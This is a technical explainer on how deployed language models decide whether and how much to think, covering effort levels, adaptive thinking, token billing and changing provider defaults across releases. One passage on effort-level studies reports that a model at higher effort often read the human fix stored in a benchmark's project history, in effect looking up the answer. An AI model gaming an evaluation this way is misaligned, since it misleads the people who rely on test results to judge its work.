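# Default reasoning modes in deployed language models: their effect on behaviour and on comparisons between releases

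## What does it mean for a model to think by default?

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can work through a question in writing before they answer it. Their makers call this text thinking, or reasoning, and users often see only a summary of it, or nothing. A model thinks by default when it writes this text unless someone turns the feature off. Many of the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in 2026 think by default, and customers cannot turn thinking off on some of them.

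In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace that works through the task step by step, and he warns against expecting it to reason literally as people do. Thinking, in this sense, is text that a model generates before or between the parts of its answer to work on the task.

### Text, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often short words and sometimes pieces of longer ones. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on all the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 steps. The calculation uses the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that were adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model answers.

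A language model computes each token from all the text so far, including what it has just written itself. Once a model has written the line 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, the 21 is part of the input for its next token. Without that line, the model has to work out everything that depends on the 21 within the calculation for that one token. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, starts its practical argument for thinking from this limitation, noting that a model that answers in a single pass must get everything right the first time, with no scratch work and no chance to drop an approach that fails.

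The same point in symbols: let q be the prompt, t the thinking and a the answer. With thinking off, the model draws its answer from P(a | q), the probability of each answer given the prompt. With thinking on, it first draws t from P(t | q) and then draws a from P(a | q, t). The overall chance of an answer is then a sum over all the thinking texts the model might have written:

P_on(a | q) = Σ_t P(t | q) · P(a | q, t)

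The same weights can produce answers with or without thinking, and the two distributions of answers may not match. They can differ in any aspect of an answer, including refusals, opinions and tone as well as arithmetic.

### One question, with thinking and without

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a developer asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the response comes in two parts. The part marked as thinking contains the steps of Euclid's algorithm (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, 147 = 7 × 21 + 0), which give 21. The part marked as text is the reply to the developer, with a heading and an explanation of the method.

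With thinking off, the model would return only the reply. It might still write out the divisions there, with each line supporting the next as in the thinking, or it might open with the number and show no working. For a calculation this small, the result is probably 21 either way, but in a long proof, a reply that opens with its conclusion has skipped the working that could have corrected it. Anthropic prints only the version with thinking. It could not have printed the other for Opus 5.5, because its interface rejects requests to turn thinking off for that model.

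A person using a chat product sees the reply, perhaps after a pause, and perhaps a summary of the thinking. A developer using the programming interface (API) gets somewhat more. On recent Claude models, the thinking part of the response is empty unless the developer asks for text, which is then a summary written by a different model. Anthropic never returns the raw thinking. OpenAI also withholds it, citing safety in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide to its o3 and o4-mini models.

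The developer does get a count of the reasoning tokens, which are the units of text a model generates while thinking, and a bill for them. OpenAI's developer page *Reasoning models* shows a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens and 162 make up the visible answer. In that example, about 86 per cent of the output charge is for text the customer cannot read.

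A second sample on the same page answers the question "What is the capital of France?" in one six-word sentence. The summary of the thinking is more than ten times as long as the reply, and much of it concerns whether to add a hint of the city's charm or keep the answer short. If the summary can be trusted, the thinking was about how to word the reply, since the fact itself took no working out.

An outside evaluator, who tests models and publishes the results, usually sees what a developer sees, and has to track both the thinking setting requested and the number of reasoning tokens returned, which are easy to confuse. Google warns that the `minimal` thinking level on its Gemini models does not guarantee that thinking is off. A Claude model with thinking on can skip it for a simple request, in which case the response contains no thinking part. Evaluators have an easier time with Together AI,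 which hosts other developers' models and returns the chain of thought as readable text in a separate field.

### Four things people call "the model"

People ordinarily use "the model" to mean four different things, and whether a change in thinking counts as a change in the model depends on which one they mean.

In its narrowest sense, "model" means a set of weights, so two systems with identical weights are the same model even if they behave differently in use. A hybrid model is one set of weights that can answer with or without thinking. Together AI distinguishes hybrid models from "reasoning only" models, which always produce reasoning tokens, and from models with adjustable effort.

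Apart from the model's weights, each request has settings that control whether the model thinks, how much effort it uses and how long its output may be. An effort level, such as low, medium or high, guides how many tokens the model uses without fixing the number. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still thinks about hard problems, but less than it would at a high level. The level also affects text outside the thinking, such as explanations and tool calls. A strict limit requires a separate setting that caps the total output. Anthropic inserts the thinking configuration and the effort level into the prompt, so changing either one changes the model's input.

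A chat application also adds a system prompt (standing instructions that its operator places ahead of the conversation), tools such as web search, and often a memory of earlier conversations. The weights behind a product can also change while its name stays the same. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, Google changed the model behind AI Mode, its conversational form of search, on 12 November 2026, without saying which model the new one replaced. A broad update of Google's search results had begun two days earlier. Anyone tracking how often AI Mode cited a website that month was therefore measuring at least two models, while the search results were also changing.

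The product name is the loosest of the four meanings. OpenAI put a model called GPT-6 Luna into the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October under the same name. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's own tests showed higher rates of factual error in the later version on all six measures, and the average answer to a set of health questions shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. Infobae does not specify whether OpenAI changed the weights, the standing instructions or a setting. One name can also cover two versions at the same time. According to Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026), OpenAI began in November to release a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation in ChatGPT's Chat tab, but left GPT-6.2 Sol unchanged in its work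 and programming products.

### What happens when a request leaves the field out

A request to a model includes the model's name and the prompt, and may include other fields such as a length limit or a thinking setting. The default is how the model behaves when the request doesn't specify a thinking setting. A developer who omits the setting in effect gets the value the provider chose. Anthropic, for example, tells developers that omitting the effort field gives exactly the same behaviour as setting it to the default level.

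The provider can change that value from one release to the next. *Adaptive thinking*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, which sells access to Claude, warns customers of one such change. A request with no thinking field runs without thinking on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with adaptive thinking on Claude Sonnet 5. In adaptive thinking, the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. An application that moves to the newer model without changing its requests will start to produce thinking, and its owner will pay for it.

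Thinking by default can cut answers short as well as raise the bill. The cap on output covers thinking and answer together, so a cap that used to leave ample room may now be too low. OpenAI warns that the model can even reach the cap while it is still thinking, in which case the customer pays for a response with nothing visible in it.

People who use a chat product are even less involved in the choice. The company behind the product sets the field for them, and it can choose a different value from the one developers get through the API.

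### Why providers choose the defaults they do

Thinking can improve the quality of answers, but it adds delay and cost. Anthropic states that thinking improves performance on mathematics, coding, analysis and long tasks with tools, and Google makes a similar claim for Gemini. Both companies charge for thinking by the token, so they have a financial interest in these claims. The way thinking works makes the claims plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the gain is or on which tasks it disappears.

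Models write one token at a time, so longer outputs take longer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) compares two models on a request for a command that lists installed software packages. GPT-5 took about 250 tokens and 10 seconds; GPT-5.1 took about 50 tokens and 2 seconds. Both models wrote about 25 tokens a second, so GPT-5.1 was faster because it wrote less. OpenAI ran both at medium effort, which shows that the same setting can produce very different amounts of text in two models from one company. The example doesn't show how turning thinking on or off affects delay.

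Longer reasoning also costs more, because all three companies charge for reasoning tokens as well as for the answer. OpenAI says a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

Companies have chosen different defaults, sometimes from one model to the next. OpenAI set GPT-5.1 to `none`, meaning no reasoning, on the grounds that this suits work where delay matters most. Its later GPT-5.5 defaults to medium effort, and most Claude models default to high. Google advises developers that a question such as "Where was DeepMind founded?" needs no thinking, while a competition mathematics problem needs a great deal. A single default has to serve both, which partly explains why providers now prefer modes that adjust the amount of thinking to the request.

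### From a separate kind of model to the default

Companies first released thinking as a separate kind of model. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, and the programmer Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* identified the main novelty as "reasoning tokens", which are invisible in the response but billed as output. DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe. According to Raschka, its training rewarded correct final answers in mathematics and code, along with the right format, and ignored the content of the reasoning trace. In 2025 thinking became a mode of general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a documentation page from June of that year, lists Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 as models on which developers could turn thinking on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash already thought by default,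 and Pro's thinking could not be turned off, but the cheaper 2.5 Flash-Lite thought only when a developer asked for it. By late 2026 thinking had become the more common default. Every Claude model from the fifth generation onwards thinks by default, though Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 do not. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives medium effort as the default for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol accepts `none` as an effort setting.

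A team that replaces an older model with a newer one, and leaves the rest of its request unchanged, gets new weights and may also get a different amount of thinking, including some where there was none before. If the new release then solves more problems, refuses fewer requests, or sounds colder, the cause could be the weights, the thinking setting, or both. The cause matters because a developer can often reverse the effect of a setting by changing one field in the request, but a change in the weights remains for as long as they use that release.

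## How does a deployed model decide whether and how much to think?

A developer can turn a model's thinking on or off, set a token budget or an effort level, or leave the choice to the model (adaptive thinking). A token budget lets the developer or the serving software (the program that runs the model) cut thinking short. Effort levels and adaptive thinking leave much of the decision to the model. In a chat product, a separate program may also choose which model answers the message.

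### The on/off switch

The developer sends a value such as `disabled`, and the provider's software adds a matching instruction to the prompt. A hybrid model then either thinks before replying or replies immediately. It has to learn what the instruction means during training.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers add control tokens, short commands that mean "think" or "don't think", to the training prompts. They pair "think" prompts with long reasoning followed by an answer, and "don't think" prompts with an answer alone. Training adjusts the weights to make these example responses more likely.

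The no-think command makes a long thinking block very unlikely, but the model can still work through a problem in its reply, because the command doesn't remove anything it has learned about doing so. How well the command works depends on the training. Wang and colleagues trained models on 20,000 examples in two ways. When they mixed thinking and no-think examples from the start, replies with thinking off averaged 2,214 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When they taught the model to think first and added the no-think examples afterwards, the average was 870. They suspect that the long thinking examples otherwise overwhelm the short ones, but they did not test this.

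### Why "off" still leaves some reasoning

Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight hybrid model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With thinking on, it solved 63 per cent of them and wrote an average of 11,394 tokens per problem. With thinking off, it solved 24 per cent and wrote an average of 4,062 tokens, still several pages per problem.

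On one geometry problem with thinking off, Qwen3-8B left the thinking block empty but worked through numbered steps in its reply, wrote "Wait — this is not correct" partway through, and finished with 51. With thinking on, it reached the right answer, 113. Wang and colleagues used a second model as a judge, and it found reasoning in the visible reply in 92 to 100 per cent of the no-think outputs from three Qwen3 models. That figure is less surprising given that the prompt for the geometry problem told the model to reason step by step. The self-corrections are better evidence that thinking behaviour carries over into no-think replies, because an older Qwen model with no thinking mode produced no words like "wait" or "hmm" on the same tests.

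The older model also differs from Qwen3-8B in other ways. Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training several versions of one base model. The version trained only on no-think examples solved 53 per cent of MATH500, using 430 tokens per problem. The hybrid version, with thinking off, solved 77 per cent but used 2,971 tokens, about seven times as many. Its MATH500 score is therefore a poor estimate of what it can do without reasoning. On AIME the gap in scores was much smaller, at 2 against 5 per cent.

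Models without a switch can behave the same way. Marie (2026) reports in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens* that several models marketed as "Instruct" versions, which are supposed to answer directly, write thousands of tokens of self-questioning on AIME problems.

Commercial models may suppress reasoning more thoroughly than these small open models, but turning thinking off has side effects there too. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5, with thinking disabled, occasionally writes a tool call as plain text or leaves internal tags in its visible answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has no setting that turns thinking off completely. Its lowest setting, `between_tools`, removes the thinking before the reply but keeps short progress notes between tool calls.

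### Fixed token budgets

A developer can set a thinking budget as a number of tokens. Older Claude models such as Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 take this number in a field called `budget_tokens`, which Anthropic has dropped from almost all its newer models. Qwen's developers document a cruder method, in which the serving software stops the model's thinking at the limit, closes the thinking block and has the model answer from what it has written so far.

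A budget limits how much a model can think, but the model does not have to use all of it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that, with a budget of 8,000 tokens, the median amount of thinking was sometimes fewer than ten tokens.

Stating a token limit in the prompt without enforcing it hardly changes how long a model thinks. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave Qwen3-14B limits between 512 and 16,384 tokens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Across that range, the median length of its thinking rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Fewer than 2 per cent of runs stayed within the 512-token limit.

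### Effort levels

An effort level is a named setting, and the model's training determines its effect. Claude has five levels, which Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes. At `low`, Claude thinks minimally, and not at all on simple tasks. At `medium`, it thinks moderately and may skip thinking for simple queries. At `high`, it thinks on most requests that benefit from it. At `xhigh`, it thinks more readily and in more depth, and `max` removes any constraint on length. OpenAI's models may also offer `none` and `minimal`, depending on the model, and OpenAI notes that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any level.

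AWS tells its customers that Claude "always thinks" at `high` and above, but Anthropic says that no level guarantees a thinking block. The evidence favours Anthropic. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to Claude Opus 5, 40 times each, at every effort level. The model did not think in any of the 720 calls at `low`, and even at the highest level it thought in only about a fifth of calls. The model may treat a forced choice between two options as simpler than a mathematics problem, so the fraction could be very different on other tasks, but any call without thinking at the highest level contradicts AWS's claim.

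*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at three effort levels and interprets a higher level as allowing longer thinking but not forcing it.

Outside the thinking, effort has its most visible effect when the model works as an agent, calling tools over many steps. According to Anthropic, Claude at low effort makes fewer tool calls, combines operations and starts work without announcing a plan. At high effort it may explain the plan first, summarise its changes in detail and write more comments in its code. The effect on ordinary replies varies by model, and on Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 effort barely changes reply length.

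Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels across eight models. For each model, they included only tasks it solved at every level, so that extra successes could not explain the extra cost. On SWE-Bench Pro's programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made 14.7 model calls per task at `low` and 28.4 at `xhigh`, and the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Part of the cost increase came from processing the task's history again with each call.

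The model's methods also changed with effort. The original test environment contained the project's history, including the human programmers' fix for each bug. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16 per cent of tasks at `low` and on 75 per cent at `xhigh`. All eight models also spent more steps checking their own work at higher effort. Results at two effort levels can therefore differ because the model did the task in a different way, which may include looking up the answer.

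Setting effort to `none` doesn't always reduce the cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls at `none` and 5.4 at `low`, and `none` cost more than four times as much. The extra calls cost more than the model saved by reasoning less in each one. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, so their figures for single tasks are noisy, but overall, costs rose with effort across models and benchmarks.

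The same level name can also mean different things on different models. Anthropic describes `medium` on Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable to `high` on Sonnet 4.6, and it recalibrated the levels again for Sonnet 5.5.

### Adaptive thinking

With adaptive thinking, the model decides whether and how much to think from only the prompt and the effort level. Anthropic says that Claude evaluates the complexity of each request and judges whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer, but doesn't describe a separate component for this. The simplest reading is that the model decides through ordinary token generation, by producing a first token that either opens a thinking block or begins the reply.

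If so, anything in the prompt can affect the decision, and Anthropic confirms in its advice to developers that wording does. Adding "Please think hard before responding." makes thinking more likely, and adding "Answer directly without deliberating." makes it less likely. Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact phrasing, and that the second instruction does not work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5. An evaluator who rewrites a prompt template may therefore change how often the model thinks without changing any setting.

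Anthropic mentions another influence in passing: thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation grows longer.

### The same problem in a longer context

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) directly tested the influence of context by giving five models the same problems under four conditions. In the baseline, the prompt contained only the problem. In the long-input condition, a long passage of Shakespeare came before the problem. In the multi-turn condition, the model had answered an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation. In the last condition, one message contained two independent problems, and the researchers divided the total amount of thinking by two to get a per-problem figure.

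The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets.

| Model | Problem alone | After long input | After an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 (74.5) | 16,415 (67.8) | 17,404 (67.0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 (72.7) | 6,252 (67.0) | 7,530 (71.0) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 (73.8) | 11,876 (64.0) | 19,831 (69.3) |
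| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 (82.8) | 19,879 (80.3) | 21,693 (82.5) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 (74.8) | 23,380 (70.8) | 30,421 (72.8) |

Irrelevant text shortened every model's thinking, by 14 to 51 per cent. An earlier turn had a weaker effect on most models, and Kimi K2 Thinking wrote slightly more after one. The largest reduction in the study was 74 per cent, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on GPQA Diamond after an earlier turn.

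The effect of shorter thinking on accuracy varied by model. Gemini's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with that 74 per cent reduction. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b cut its thinking by about two thirds after the long input, and its accuracy fell from 78 to 58 per cent. In a follow-up with repeated runs on 30 of the olympiad problems, the losses were mainly on the medium and hard ones.

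The models seem to have understood the problems despite the added Shakespeare. Rodionov and colleagues read the thinking of one model, Qwen3-32B, and found only brief remarks that the extra text was irrelevant. With the extra text, the model used only about 12 per cent fewer tokens to reach a first candidate answer, but 36 per cent fewer after that answer, where a model usually checks its work.

A further experiment separated the effect of the context from that of the thinking the model had already written. The researchers took thinking that was almost complete, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write them again after different prompts. The model ended its thinking within those 64 tokens in 21 per cent of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46 per cent when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem. The preceding thinking was identical, so the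 context alone made the model more likely to stop.

The effect was weaker with thinking off, but it persisted. On MATH500, the long input cut Qwen3.5-27B's thinking by 53 per cent with thinking on, and its reply by 19 per cent with thinking off. The conditions were artificial, since the long input was a play, which few people would put before a mathematics problem. But benchmarks usually present questions one at a time, so users who ask them in the middle of a long conversation may get much less thinking at the same setting than the benchmark measured.

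### Thinking between tool calls

A model that uses tools can think at several points in one response. It may think, search the web, read the results, think again and run another search before it replies. Anthropic calls this interleaved thinking and turns it on automatically wherever adaptive thinking runs. Most of the thinking usually happens in the first request after a new user message. Later requests that only process tool results may involve no thinking, even at `max` effort.

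The whole sequence, from the user's message to the final reply, has to run in a single thinking mode. If a developer changes the setting partway through, the interface disables thinking for that request without reporting an error. An evaluation program with this mistake would record thinking as on even though part of the task ran without it.

Whether earlier thinking stays in the conversation depends on the model. Claude Opus models from 4.5 onwards, Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models keep the thinking from all previous turns in their input. Older Claude models keep it only until the current turn ends. Retained thinking takes up space in the context window, which limits how much text a model can process at once, and the customer pays for it again as input. Anthropic states that keeping it does not harm performance. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6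 receive different input at the tenth question in a conversation, even if every visible message is the same.

### Routing between models

Some products choose the model as well as the setting. A router estimates how much work the user's message needs and sends it to a faster or a slower model. The answer may not show which model produced it.

A cascade makes the choice later, after a model has produced an answer. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) summarises an early design called FrugalGPT, which passes a query up through a series of models and stops at the first one whose answer is good enough. Sun and colleagues tried both approaches with effort levels in place of models. The models could not reliably pick the right level from a description of the task. For every model and benchmark, starting at the lowest level and moving up only after a failed check did at least as well as always using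 the highest level. It also cost less for most of the proprietary models. The method needs a reliable way to check answers, which programming benchmarks provide but requests for advice do not.

Switching models mid-conversation can also remove earlier thinking. A Claude model can read only some other models' thinking blocks, and the interface drops the rest. According to Anthropic, switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 loses the reasoning from earlier turns, but on Anthropic's own interface, switching the other way keeps it.

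### Better reasoning, or an earlier stop?

When a model at low effort gives a good answer in 500 tokens, it may have reasoned more efficiently or stopped at a lucky moment, and comparing final answers doesn't show which. Carlon and colleagues instead compared runs on the same question at the same number of reasoning tokens. If a run was still going at that point, they cut it off, closed the thinking block and took the answer option the model rated most probable. They used GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

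This method detects the benefit of thinking. Qwen3-14B answered 50.4 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly with no reasoning, 60.0 per cent when its reasoning was cut off at 512 tokens and 76.6 per cent at 8,192, close to the 76.8 per cent it reached when allowed to finish.

A prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concision shortened Qwen3-14B's thinking by 12 to 17 per cent. At equal numbers of tokens, accuracy changed by no more than two points and in no consistent direction, so the prompt mostly made the model stop sooner. A different instruction, to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer, raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens from 59.7 to 63.5 per cent. Some of that gain came from runs that had finished in time, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher where neither run had finished, which suggests that the thinking itself had improved a little. By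 2,048 tokens the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers tested effort levels on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They let a run at low or medium effort finish, then cut the high-effort run at the same length. The lower-effort answers were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 points. That gap is large, but it compares finished reasoning with reasoning cut off at the point where the other run ended. When both runs were cut at 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. In pairs where neither had finished, the differences were small and did not consistently favour either effort level.

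On these models, effort mainly sets when the model stops. Lower effort does better under a tight deadline, but high effort can overtake it when it has time to finish. If an evaluator gives every setting the same small output cap, more effort may therefore appear to make a model worse, because the cap cuts off the high-effort runs before they reach an answer.

### Requested and realised thinking

Under all of these controls, requested thinking (the setting in the request) can differ from realised thinking (what the model wrote). In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort used no reasoning tokens in 99.1 per cent of calls.

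The API response contains some evidence of whether the model thought and how much. Anthropic reports the number of thinking tokens used in `usage.output_tokens_details.thinking_tokens`, which corresponds to the reasoning-token count in OpenAI's usage record. This number covers the full thinking, so the length of a visible summary is not a substitute for it.

OpenAI's responses can also show which effort setting was used, though only the token count shows how much the model thought. When Moon left out the effort field, each of three GPT-5.6 models returned `medium`, which confirmed the documented default.

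A thinking-token count above zero proves that the model thought, but a count of zero can mean either that thinking was off or that the model skipped it. Moon sent one easy task to Claude Opus 4.8, where thinking is off by default, and to Sonnet 5, where adaptive thinking is on. Both returned no thinking block and zero thinking tokens, so the responses alone did not show which model had been able to think.

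The difference appears on harder tasks. Moon ran Sonnet 5 on the 30 AIME problems of 2026, five times each with effort set to `high` and five times each with the field left out. Since `high` is the default, the two requests should behave identically, and the model thought in 141 and 140 of 150 calls respectively. But the calls with an explicit `high` cost about 15 per cent more on average. This may be because Moon always sent them first within each pair, or it may be chance, given only 30 problems. Two batches of equivalent requests can evidently differ by that much, so it is worth comparing the realised counts before attributing a difference to a setting or a new release.

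The count of thinking tokens also leaves out reasoning in the visible reply. Qwen3-8B corrected itself on the geometry problem after an empty thinking block, so its count would be zero. To see how much work a model did with thinking off, an evaluator has to look at total output length and, for an agent, the number of calls.

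## Which defaults have changed, and what followed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all changed what their models do when a request doesn't specify a thinking setting. Anthropic switched thinking on with the fifth generation of Claude. OpenAI switched reasoning off with GPT-5.1 and back on with GPT-5.5. Google lowered its default level from `high` in the preview of Gemini 3 Flash to `medium` in Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of these companies have also changed how much thinking a given level produces, or removed the option to turn thinking off.

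### Anthropic switches thinking on

Claude Sonnet 5 was the first Sonnet model to think by default, and Sonnet 5.5 does too, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. Anthropic made the same change to the Opus series between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Companies revise their documentation, so the last column of the table gives both the source and the date of the copy.

| Model | With no thinking field | Can a developer turn thinking off? | Source and date of copy |
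|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Off | Yes | Anthropic, 25 Nov 2026 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Off | Yes | Anthropic, 25 Nov 2026 |
| Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | Off | Yes | Anthropic, 31 Aug 2026 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | Yes | Anthropic, 25 Nov 2026 |
| Opus 5 | On | Yes, at `high` effort or below | Anthropic, 31 Aug 2026 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5 and 5.1 | On | No | AWS, 4 Nov 2026 |
| Haiku 5.5 | On, at `medium` effort | Yes, at `high` effort or below | AWS, 4 Nov 2026 |
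| Sonnet 5.5 | On | Only the thinking before the reply, at `high` effort or below | Anthropic, 25 Nov 2026 |

Developers who had never set the thinking field got no error when they moved to a newer model, but those who had turned thinking off were more likely to notice a change. For example, Opus 5 rejects requests that combine `disabled` with `xhigh` effort, which Opus 4.8 accepts. AWS warns that Sonnet 5 also rejects a budget of zero tokens, which some programs use to turn thinking off.

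The change can also show up in the format of the response, which may begin with a thinking block when thinking is on. This breaks programs that treat the first block as the reply instead of looking for the text block. Sonnet 5 also hides the thinking text by default, whereas Sonnet 4.6 returns a summary of any thinking it does. A developer who moves from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 therefore gets more thinking, but no record of what it contained unless they ask for a summary.

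An adaptive model can still skip thinking, and Opus 5 did so in most calls on the moral dilemmas in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. The change therefore probably matters most for long or difficult tasks.

### OpenAI goes from medium to none and back

GPT-5 reasons at `medium` effort by default, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5*. Its lowest setting, `minimal`, still allows some reasoning. GPT-5.1 introduced `none`, which prevents the model from using reasoning tokens, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* lists it as the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives the same default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The default returned to `medium` with GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's reference pages *GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

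| Model | With no effort setting | Can a developer turn reasoning off? | Source and date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | `medium` | No, the lowest level is `minimal` | OpenAI, undated; OpenAI, 21 Oct 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | `none` | Yes | OpenAI, 5 Sep 2026 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | `none` | Yes | OpenAI, 5 Sep 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | `medium` | Yes | OpenAI, 6 Sep 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | `medium` | Yes | OpenAI, 25 Aug 2026 |
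| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning on | No | OpenAI, 22 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | `medium` | Yes | OpenAI, 22 Nov 2026; OpenAI, 25 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | `medium` | No | OpenAI, 22 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | `medium` | Yes | OpenAI, 25 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Reasoning on | No | OpenAI, 22 Nov 2026 |

A developer who moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 by changing only the model's name went from moderate reasoning to none. OpenAI's four pieces of advice for this move don't mention the new default, although it is listed in the next section of the same page. In one of them, OpenAI warns that GPT-5.1 can be so concise that its answers are incomplete. OpenAI links this to better-calibrated use of reasoning tokens, but GPT-5.1 uses none by default.

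When GPT-5.4's reasoning effort is set to `none`, OpenAI suggests asking the model to "think" or outline its steps before it answers. This moves some of the reasoning into the visible reply.

The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 had the opposite effect, since an unchanged request now produced reasoning. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* recommends keeping the current effort level at first. OpenAI's later guide to GPT-6 is more precise and recommends keeping the "current effective" effort. A developer who never set the level on GPT-5.4 has an effective level of `none` and must send `none` explicitly to keep it.

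The default also determines whether some other settings work. GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, only when effort is `none`. Because `none` is the default for GPT-5.4, a request that sets a temperature and leaves out the effort works. For the GPT-6 models, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature unless they set effort to `none`. A developer complained about this dependence and the "constantly-changing default reasoning.effort per new model" on OpenAI's forum, in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*.

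In another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, developers compiled their own table of accepted effort levels and checked it against the API. They describe `gpt-5-chat-latest` as a model without reasoning, but its similarly named successors in the GPT-5 series as models that always reason a little.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also changed the default for reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. Older models receive only the reasoning from the current turn, while GPT-5.6 models also receive earlier reasoning unless the developer limits them to the current turn. OpenAI reports the mode used in each response, so developers can check it. A test made of single questions would miss this change because the first turn has no earlier reasoning to keep.

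### The same level can mean a different amount of thinking

Setting the effort level explicitly protects a developer from a new default, but the meaning of the level can also change. Anthropic recalibrated all the levels for Sonnet 5.5 and warns in its guide that a level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as it did on Sonnet 5. The guide doesn't give the size or direction of the change. Anthropic also changed the token allocation behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

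Developers who used a token budget have an even less certain starting point, because Anthropic says there is no fixed conversion from budgets to effort levels. Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a budget such as 10,000 tokens, though Anthropic has deprecated the setting, and Sonnet 5.5 accepts only effort levels. Anthropic recommends running evaluations at two or three levels.

Counting thinking tokens is a better check than comparing level names, but token counts aren't directly comparable either. The same text takes about 30 per cent more tokens on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 4.6, though the figure varies with the content. If Sonnet 4.6 writes 1,000 tokens of thinking and Sonnet 5.5 writes 1,300, they have written roughly the same amount of text.

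When a developer changes models, OpenAI recommends keeping the old effort level at first, while Anthropic recommends testing a range of levels again. Keeping the level makes it easier to trace a difference to its cause, because fewer parts of the request change. However, the amount of thinking may still change under the same level name. Retesting is the better way to find a good setting for the new model.

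### Removing the off switch

Anthropic and OpenAI don't let developers turn thinking off on several of the newer models in the two tables, or on Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI tells developers who used `none` to switch to `low` on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The `low` setting keeps reasoning short, but the model may still reason, which `none` prevented.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept the option on some of their faster, cheaper models, including Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Developers tend to use these models for large numbers of simple requests, where the delay and cost of thinking are hardest to justify. Neither company gives this as its reason, but it fits their advice on when to use low effort.

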